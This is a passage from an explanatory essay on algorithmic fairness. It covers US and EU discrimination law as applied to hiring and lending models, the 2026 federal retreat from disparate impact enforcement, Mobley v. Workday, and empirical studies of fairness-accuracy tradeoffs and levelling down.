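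The court later finds that 500 people from Eastside have new convictions, compared with 400 from Westside, and concludes that the Eastside score was, if anything, too low. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, they get scores of 50% for Eastside and 40% for Westside. Both scores are accurate for people treated as these defendants were, but the real ten-point difference between the groups resulted from a six-point mistake.

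Correcting the old arrest records would no longer remove the gap, because former defendants from Eastside really do have more convictions now. The court would not discover its part in causing this by checking calibration. To find out, it would have to release some people from Eastside whom it would normally jail, and see how many were convicted again.

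## What counts as discrimination in law?

The court that jailed too many people from Eastside did not mean to harm them. In American law, lack of intent is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. But it does not excuse disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Most of the argument concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Other statutes cover housing, credit and schools, and the Constitution limits discrimination by governments.

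### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The clearest form of disparate treatment is basing a decision on the protected attribute. An employer that keeps women out of a dangerous job breaks the law even if it wants to protect them. When a rule doesn't mention the attribute, a person challenging it as disparate treatment must prove that the decision-maker intended the effect.

The leading case on intention is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), about the hiring preference for veterans mentioned earlier. Massachusetts ranked every qualified veteran above everyone else for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney did well in the exams but kept losing jobs to men with lower scores. The legislators must have known that the law would harm women's chances, but the Supreme Court upheld it because they had passed it "in spite of" that harm, not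 "because of" it.

Under that standard, a case over a predictive model is hard to win. For example, suppose an employer knows that its model gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges, but keeps using it because it predicts well. The employer is probably acting only in spite of the effect on women.

*Feeney* was a constitutional case, and the Court had already ruled in 1976 that a racial disparity alone does not violate the Constitution. A defendant who challenged COMPAS on constitutional grounds would therefore need more than ProPublica's error rates.

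### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers far more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

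A disparate-impact case today has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum that attacks the doctrine as usually applied. An applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

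Suppose an employer uses a model to decide whom to interview. The model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history, which are more common among women because more women than men have taken time off to raise children. A second model uses the results of a short work test instead of employment gaps.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | |
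| Interviewed under the first model | 120 (60%) | 42 (42%) | 70% |
| Interviewed under the second model | 112 (56%) | 50 (50%) | 89% |

For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule from their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The first model falls short, at 70%. It would have reached 80% by selecting 48 women instead of 42.

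The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. An employer that interviews 98% of men and 90% of women passes easily, because the women's rate is 92% of the men's, even though it rejects women five times as often. With only a few applicants, one person can change the result, so courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance.

At the second step, the employer might show that people with gaps in their history tend to do worse at the job. The Guidelines call such evidence "validation". But if the second model picks equally good workers at no extra cost, a woman the first model rejected can win at the third step.

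Applicants also have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to make employers prove business necessity, which *Wards Cove* had not required, but it kept the rule about identifying a practice. It made an exception for decision processes whose parts can't be separated for analysis, which may help people challenging a complicated model.

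### Where do the fairness measures fit?

Title VII does not cover loans, but regulators have applied a similar test to credit. Our lender approves 25% of group A and 75% of group B, a ratio of one-third. It can answer that applicants with high scores default three times as often as those with low scores. But if it scores people by address, it has a problem at the third step, because using credit histories would let it lend to 400 people in group A and 800 in group B, and make more money. The ratio would still be only 50%, but a lender with no better alternative could defend it.

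None of the usual statistical measures matches a legal test exactly. A defendant can lose a disparate impact case even if its model is calibrated, or win one even if the model fails the four-fifths rule.

| Idea of fairness | Nearest legal idea | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected attribute | Avoiding disparate treatment | Choosing a neutral trait in order to exclude a group is still disparate treatment |
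| Demographic parity | The first step of a disparate impact case | The employer can justify a gap |
| Calibration within groups | Business necessity | A score can predict performance well overall and still be too low for women |
| Equalized odds | None | Unequal error rates may help to show that a better model exists |
| Individual fairness | Title VII's protection of "any individual" | An employer may treat similar people differently for reasons unrelated to a protected attribute |

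The second step, showing business necessity, may be too easy to meet with a predictive model. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the model itself is usually evidence of business necessity, because an algorithm keeps whatever predicts the chosen outcome. It is often more useful to ask whether that outcome is the right one to predict. For example, a model trained on supervisors' ratings may predict those ratings very well even if the supervisors are prejudiced.

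### Can an employer correct a disparity?

An employer may break the law by how it removes a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white candidates had done better than others on a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact case. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the people who would have been promoted. To take such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven did not have one.

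Some of the corrections described earlier are illegal in hiring. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported each applicant's aptitude test score as a rank within their racial group, which resembles Roemer's method for equalising opportunity. Congress banned the practice in 1991, along with separate cutoffs by race, sex, religion or national origin. This rules out setting a different threshold for each group, which is how Hardt and colleagues would usually achieve equal opportunity.

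Choosing a different model before anyone has applied is safer. The Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Replacing the model that penalises employment gaps with one that uses a work test takes nothing from anyone who has already earned an interview, and every applicant then faces the same rule. Hellman argues that a developer may also use race to decide which other traits a model should consider, since this is not the same as treating two applicants differently because of their race.

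The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's new admissions policy. The appeals court had upheld that policy, so the strict view is not settled law.

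Recent decisions have nevertheless moved in that direction. The Supreme Court rejected race-conscious college admissions in 2023. In *Ames* (2025), it held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard to prove disparate treatment. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. None of these decisions abolished disparate impact under Title VII, and in *Ricci* the Court expressly left open whether that part of the law is constitutional.

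### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. These included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the commission told its field offices that September to close all their disparate impact investigations by the end of the month. It sent letters to people whose claims rested only on disparate impact, allowing them to sue on their own, and one of them sued the commission for closing her case. The commission also cut many of the statisticians and economists it would need to bring disparate impact cases involving AI.

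In its memorandum of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that courts have read disparate impact into Title VII and that Congress accepted this reading in 1991. But it concluded that the EEOC's version of disparate impact is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions based on race, and it proposed narrowing each step of a disparate-impact case.

Applicants would have to show from the start that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Applicants would also have to prove that an alternative worked just as well, including on cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable. Disparate impact would then serve mainly to expose hidden discriminatory intent.

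*Griggs* gives this reading some support. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was reason to suspect its motives. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that the company had not intended to discriminate. Presuming that a test is job-related also fits badly with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to prove that it is. The memorandum bases its demanding standard for alternatives partly on *Wards Cove*, although the Act directs courts to apply the law on that point as it stood the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

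Lawyers disagree about which agencies the memorandum binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency. Neither treats it as a court ruling. CBS News expects the memorandum to make claims filed with the EEOC harder to win.

Other changes followed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. In July, the Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar decision, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers should use criminal records. The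 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already proposed, in November 2025, to remove disparate impact from its credit rules.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the target for a final decision and January 2027 as the date it would take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

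Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII. Applicants could still bring disparate impact cases, and employers would still have to prove business necessity, but they would have no official method for doing so. Some former agency leaders consider the memorandum a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops checking its hiring model may lose a private lawsuit, while one that finds and corrects a disparity may face a charge of disparate treatment.

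Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memorandum has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep using hiring tests. The National Law Review article suggests that employers keep analysing their data, but through their lawyers, so that the results stay confidential. This protects employers but makes it harder for a rejected applicant to find out what the employer knew.

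### States go the other way

New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish the results, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend to discriminate. The law also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, so an employer there could not copy our lender's address-based model to exclude group A. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. Whether and how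 an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a case.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering loans, housing and medical care as well as jobs. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unjustified disparate impact. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 order against state regulation of AI, saying that it might force models to give false answers to avoid disparities.

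The EEOC proposes to stop collecting employers' annual figures on their workers' race and sex. A Colorado law described in Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* requires employers to keep reporting this information to the state even if the federal requirement ends.

### Suing the company that made the software

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of how these laws apply to AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests no person had read his application. In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

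Workday argued that it only supplies software and that discrimination law covers employers, not their suppliers. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of screening out applicants. On this theory, a company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable just because an employer used one to sort applicants. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, but kept the disparate impact claims.

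In 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

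Workday denies the claims, saying that its software doesn't make hiring decisions and assesses only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. The second point is a better answer to a charge of disparate treatment than to one of disparate impact, since screening by qualifications can still put a group at a disadvantage. The rulings so far concern only which claims can proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

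If the agent theory succeeds, applicants won't have to sue each employer separately over the same model. The change in federal policy may matter less here than elsewhere, because private plaintiffs are bringing the case. The age claim relies on a different statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its argument.

### Should disparate impact liability survive?

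Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends the doctrine as a way to check whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Nobody could prove a bad intention in such a case, because there may not have been one, but an applicant can at least show a disparity in the results.

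The main argument against disparate impact is that it encourages quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. An employer may therefore find it cheaper to hire the right proportions of each group than to defend its requirements in court. Validating a requirement can be expensive. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one common kind of validation study, which compares scores with later job performance. Opponents also think it unfair to hold an employer responsible for disparities that began in schools or in other people's decisions. Eidelson makes a similar objection to blaming the lender for what happened to Darnell.

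The worry about quotas is reasonable if employers can't prove business necessity at an acceptable cost. But that is a reason to simplify the proof, not to accept any rational purpose. Our lender's address-based model has a rational purpose because people in Eastside default more often. The lender would probably win under the memorandum's approach, even though it refuses 200 safe borrowers it could easily identify. Disparate impact liability seems most useful to me in cases like this, where somebody has been careless and the better alternative costs little or nothing.

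### Europe's different line

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, even without bad intent. Apart from specific exceptions, the decision-maker can't justify it as useful. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices, even though sex helped to predict their costs.

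Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This test resembles the steps of a disparate impact case, but the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination differs from the American one. In a 2015 case, an electricity company had hung its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, where people could hardly read them, and much lower elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted because most residents were Roma, and that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could also complain.

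In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that developers can't turn these rules into a formula. European courts have no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule. They decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence is sufficient. They have often relied on common sense instead of statistics. Wachter and colleagues want judges to keep making these decisions, but with better statistics.

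They suggest comparing a group's share of the people refused with its share of those accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Group A makes up 75% of the people our lender refuses and 25% of those it accepts. But the difference disappears if we compare only people with the same address, because the lender refuses everyone in Eastside and accepts everyone in Westside. A judge would still have to decide whether address was a legitimate basis for comparison.

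In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), the same three researchers criticise measures such as equalized odds for taking past outcomes as the standard. If a company had promoted too few women, a model that reproduced its decisions perfectly would make no errors for either sex, and so would satisfy equalized odds. Wachter and colleagues call such measures "bias preserving" and argue that, because EU law aims to reduce existing inequality, anyone who uses one should have to justify that choice. The argument is good when the recorded outcome is a past human decision, but weaker when the outcome is a medical fact, as in the example of the babies with a disorder caused by pollution, because there we want the model to preserve the difference between the groups.

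Checking a model for any of these disparities usually requires data on people's protected attributes, but EU privacy law restricts the use of some of this data, including data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes a limited exception for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending. Their developers may use such data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. They must also protect the data and delete it afterwards. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring and lending until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to check for bias.

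## What does a fairness rule cost, and who pays?

A lender that must treat two groups equally in some respect has fewer decision rules to choose from. If it was already using the most profitable rule, this requirement cannot increase its profit. The same is true of accuracy or any other goal for which a model is already optimal.

Suppose again that our lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses two on each default. The original rule earns 400 units, because 800 borrowers repay and 200 default. Refusing 500 people in each group cuts the profit to 100 units, because the lender refuses 250 low scorers in group B and lends to 250 high scorers in group A instead, which adds 100 defaults. The cost of a rule like this depends on how many borrowers it replaces and how much riskier their replacements are.

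This reasoning is of little use if the goal or the data are faulty. For example, the hospital algorithm predicted cost instead of illness, so giving more places to Black patients would have made it worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Many models also have room to improve. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites research in which collecting more data, or allowing for bias in existing data, made models both fairer and more accurate.

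### Jail in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how fairness conditions on courts' jailing decisions would affect violent crime. Using the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, they trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, without race as an input. For each fairness condition, they then looked for the rule that met it and would prevent the most violent crime while jailing 30% of defendants.

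"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proves that, without any fairness condition, the best rule uses one risk threshold for everybody. Under any other rule, the court jails someone while releasing someone riskier, and it could prevent more crime by swapping the two. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates usually requires a different threshold for each race.

| Fairness condition | Share of jailed defendants who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
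|---|---|---|
| Jail the same share of each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Jail the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. If a court jails 300 of every 1,000 defendants, 17% of those jailed is 51 low-risk people, and 51 riskier defendants are released in their place.

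The single threshold has drawbacks too, and they fall mostly on Black defendants. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* estimates that the threshold would jail 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%.

The estimates assume that all violent crimes are equally bad and all detentions equally harmful, and they leave out long-term effects. If jail does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, as Robert Long suggests, a single threshold may not be best even without a fairness condition. The estimates also count arrests rather than crimes, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is close to what victims report. Jailing 30% of defendants is also a choice. A court could jail fewer people,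 or supervise risky defendants in the community, which would reduce the harm its mistakes do to both races.

### Help in Kansas and El Salvador

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making predictions fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four programmes with limited resources. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect for dangerous conditions. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to identify the 10,000 students in one state most likely to drop out. The fourth programme was hypothetical and used public data to identify 1,000 classroom funding requests that were likely to fail.

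Their fairness condition required each programme to reach the same share of those in need in every group, which means equal false negative rates. They met it by giving each group its own threshold while keeping the list the same length. In Kansas, the unadjusted models had reached white people in need 40% to 100% more often than Black people in need, and the adjustment brought the two rates close together. In all four programmes, the share of places going to people or buildings that needed them changed by less than one percentage point.

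The swaps can explain much of the contrast with Broward. If the Kansas programme replaced 30 people at 50% risk with 30 at 47%, it could expect to reach about one fewer person in need, out of 500. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists make swaps with such small losses possible, because many people in need are just below the threshold as well as just above it. A programme with a longer list might have to move its thresholds further. They also expect larger losses where a model predicts much less well for one group than for another.

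They did not test these explanations, and in Kansas the cost stayed negligible at every list length they tried. The choice of fairness condition may also matter, since they did not try giving each group an equal share of the places. Their four cases show that a large cost is not inevitable, but a court can't predict its own cost from them.

People can also lose something when a programme stays as accurate as before. The Kansas list always had 500 places, so each place the adjustment gave to a Black resident would otherwise have gone to someone else.

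*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) compared accuracy with several measures of fairness on four standard datasets, including COMPAS. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under small adjustments and fell noticeably under large ones. We should expect this if a model first makes the swaps that reduce accuracy least. Results were erratic on a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates from small samples.

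### Closing a gap by helping nobody

Demographic parity requires a lender to refuse the same share of each group, without setting how large that share should be. The lender in our example refuses half of each group, but one that cared only about profit would refuse three-quarters.

| Rule | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 250 | 750 | 200 | 400 |
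| Equal shares, at the lender's preferred level | 250 | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Equal shares, half of each group | 500 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| At least half of each group | 500 | 750 | 350 | 200 |

In the second row, 500 people in group B lose their loans, including 400 who would have repaid, and nobody in group A gains. This is another case of levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is a common result of how researchers enforce fairness.

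Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system catches 70, which also causes more false alarms. If the hospital won't accept any more false alarms, it can still close the gap by missing ten more cancers among white patients, but this doesn't help any Black patients.

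This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers commonly ask for the most accurate model that has equal detection rates, and the way to get one with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both groups. Catching 80 cancers among Black patients would mean changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by making results worse for the better-served group. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

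Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum for every group, such as catching at least 80% of cancers. The hospital then gains nothing by missing cancers among white patients. It has to pay for more scans, and more healthy people have scans they don't need. The last row of the lending table shows a minimum of this kind. It costs the lender no more than levelling down does, and 750 more people get loans, although 250 more default.

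Not every loss to a better-served group is levelling down. When places are limited, as in Kansas, one group can gain only if another loses. Levelling down can also put pressure on those in charge, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. But it is hard to see what a hospital would achieve by missing more cancers in the group it serves better.

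Some fairness methods make every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found this in programs that classify images. Such programs can learn their training images almost perfectly for every group, so a fairness rule applied to those images has almost nothing to correct. On new images, the gaps between groups narrowed because accuracy fell for every group, and fell most for the best-served groups. Zietlow and colleagues got better results by creating extra training images for the group with the worst accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adjusted thresholds to equalise error rates, and accuracy again fell for every group, by a similar amount for each combination of race and sex.

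Losses like these are avoidable if a better model exists. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) proposes considering only models that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off, and choosing the fairest of those. This rules out losses that benefit no one, but someone still has to decide how much one group should give up for another.

### Who pays for fairer advertising?

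An advertising platform can also level down by showing fewer job or housing advertisements to the group that used to see more of them. In a simulation described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a fairness rule left men worse off and women no better off when competition for users' attention was strong. Requiring the platform to show as many advertisements as before prevented this, and the platform then bore the cost.

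Something similar may have happened at Meta, which had agreed with the US Justice Department to even out who sees housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested 36 pairs of identical advertisements, running one in each pair with Meta's fairness system and the other without it. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the audience's racial mix differed from the expected mix by more than 10% without the system and by less than 10% with it. But advertisements cost more to show with the system, so the same budget bought fewer showings. Advertisers therefore paid for part of the improvement, and some people never saw an advertisement they would otherwise have seen.

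The settlement also counts how many times an advertisement is shown instead of how many people see it. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The test was small, with a budget of $20 for each advertisement. The two copies also went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected the costs.

### When an extra loan does harm

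In the last row of the lending table, the bank lends to 250 more people in group A, and 150 of them default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to a group's credit scores after a bank lends to more of its members.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 80. (A higher credit score is better, unlike our lender's risk score.) Someone with a 20% chance of default can expect to gain 24 points from a loan, while someone with a 60% chance can expect to lose 28. Under the original rule, our lender makes 250 loans in group A, all to low-risk people, and the average credit score across the group's 1,000 members rises by 6 points. If it also lends to 250 high-risk people, the average instead ends up 1 point below where it started. The rule meant to help group A leaves it worse off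 on this measure, although the 100 extra borrowers who repay gain.

Liu and colleagues prove that, as a bank lends to more of a group, the group's average score first rises and then falls. A bank that maximises profit will not lower that average if a default hurts the bank more than the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. A bank that must lend to the same share of each group may lower the disadvantaged group's average, especially if that group is small, because bad loans to a small group can cost the bank less than refusing good customers in a large one. Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, or in some cases to fewer than a profit-maximising bank would make.

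The case for extra loans is stronger if the bank has been underestimating how likely the group is to repay, because it then refuses people who would benefit, and a fairness rule may correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest limiting how much profit the bank should give up and choosing the loans that raise the group's scores most. In our example, a loan helps borrowers whose chance of default is below about 38%, while the lender breaks even at 33%. Lending to people with a chance of default between those figures would help them at little cost to the lender, but our lender has no such applicants.

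This simple model follows one round of lending, assumes that a refusal leaves a person's credit score unchanged, and uses the score as a proxy for how well people are doing. But a family that keeps its home because of a loan may be better off even if its score later falls.

More recent work has found cases in which the lender gains too. Suppose an applicant has a 35% chance of default, so the lender expects to lose 0.05 of a repaid loan's profit by lending to her. If she repays and her risk falls to 25%, her next loan will earn 0.25 on average. The lender can expect about 0.16 from the next round, after allowing for the 35% chance that she defaults and gets no second loan. That is more than it expected to lose on the first. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a fairer rule can in this way be better for one side and no worse for the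 other once people's scores have changed. In simulations with American credit data, rules that gave fairness only a little weight did worse than some fairer rule.

Their argument depends on people close to the lender's break-even point. Only 40% of our high scorers repay, and lending to one loses 0.8 on average, so even a risk-free second loan would not make up the loss. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers have gained. If the lender measures success by accuracy, its results can improve because defaults have ruined some people's scores and made those people easier to classify.

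### Compared with a judge

The crime figures for Broward County compare each fairness condition with the best rule a model could produce, but no court was using that rule. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues instead compared an algorithm with the decisions of New York City judges. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities in jailing could shrink at the same time. The algorithm kept most of its advantage over the judges even when it had to release every racial group at the same rate.

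An algorithm with a fairness condition can therefore result in more crime than the best algorithm without one and still improve on what courts do now. If an algorithm cut crime from 100 to 75 and a fairness condition then added 9%, the total would be about 82. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines figures from the New York and Broward studies, which measured different outcomes in different places. "Crime" in the New York estimates mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that state law required judges to consider.

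The New York researchers used differences in leniency among judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and asked which of them the algorithm would jail to match the jailing rates of stricter judges. This works only if lenient and strict judges see similar cases and are about equally good at choosing whom to release. The results also come from simulations that assume every court does what the algorithm recommends.

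Judges can ignore an algorithm's recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override the default if they gave a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The study covers only one state, and judges may have known things about the defendants that the records left out. But an auditor who checked only the risk scores would have missed this disparity, because it arose when judges decided whether to override the default.

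## Can a decision be made fair by fixing the model?

Many critics of algorithmic fairness think that Kentucky's case, in which the unfairness arose outside the risk scores, is typical. In their view, fairness depends on the whole process that leads to a decision, including the people, rules and institutions around the model, so adjusting the model may leave the unfair part unchanged.

### What a model leaves out

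In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that programmers learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore whatever surrounds it, and that fairness researchers do the same when they study a model's data and predictions. But the model doesn't decide whether a defendant goes home. Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of systems such as criminal justice and employment, and that calling a tool fair on its own is a category error.

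Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity by recommending jail for 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. If judges follow every recommendation about Black defendants but release ten of the 30 white defendants the model recommended jailing, the court jails 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. A developer therefore can't promise equal treatment without knowing how judges will respond to the model's recommendations.

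Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, and they describe four more. Software that suits one court may not suit another where people have different concerns about fairness. A lawful dismissal and a racist one are the same under a formula about outcomes, because the employee loses her job either way. A new tool can also change the institution that adopts it. For example, sentencing has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for dangerousness may lead judges to think mostly about keeping people locked up. Finally, anyone who starts with a model and only then considers its setting never asks whether to build one.

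These are good reasons not to certify a model as fair and stop there, but "category error" is too strong. If a lender's scores overstate group A's risk, the scores are flawed, and anyone who relies on them will probably treat group A unfairly. Selbst and colleagues offer the milder practical advice that developers should evaluate a model together with at least one part of its social setting, such as the judge who reads the score.

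### Changing what surrounds the decision

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) contrasts formal fairness with substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns a single decision and requires that everyone face the same standard. A decision is substantively fair only if it doesn't help to keep one social group below another. A court with perfect predictions would be formally fair, since it would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. But if discrimination has left Black defendants more likely to reoffend, the court would still jail a larger share of them. Green thinks this would in effect punish Black communities for the conditions that discrimination forced on them.

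Green argues that the conflict between fairness measures is so troubling because of two other problems. Injustice has given one group a higher rate of the outcome being predicted, and the decision harms people with high scores. Green's "relational response" is to reduce the difference between the groups, for example through better access to education and housing. His "structural response" is to reduce the harm the decision does to people with high scores.

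The method has three steps. A reformer first asks whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the usual fairness measures are appropriate. Otherwise, the reformer looks for relational and structural changes, and only then considers whether an algorithm could help with them.

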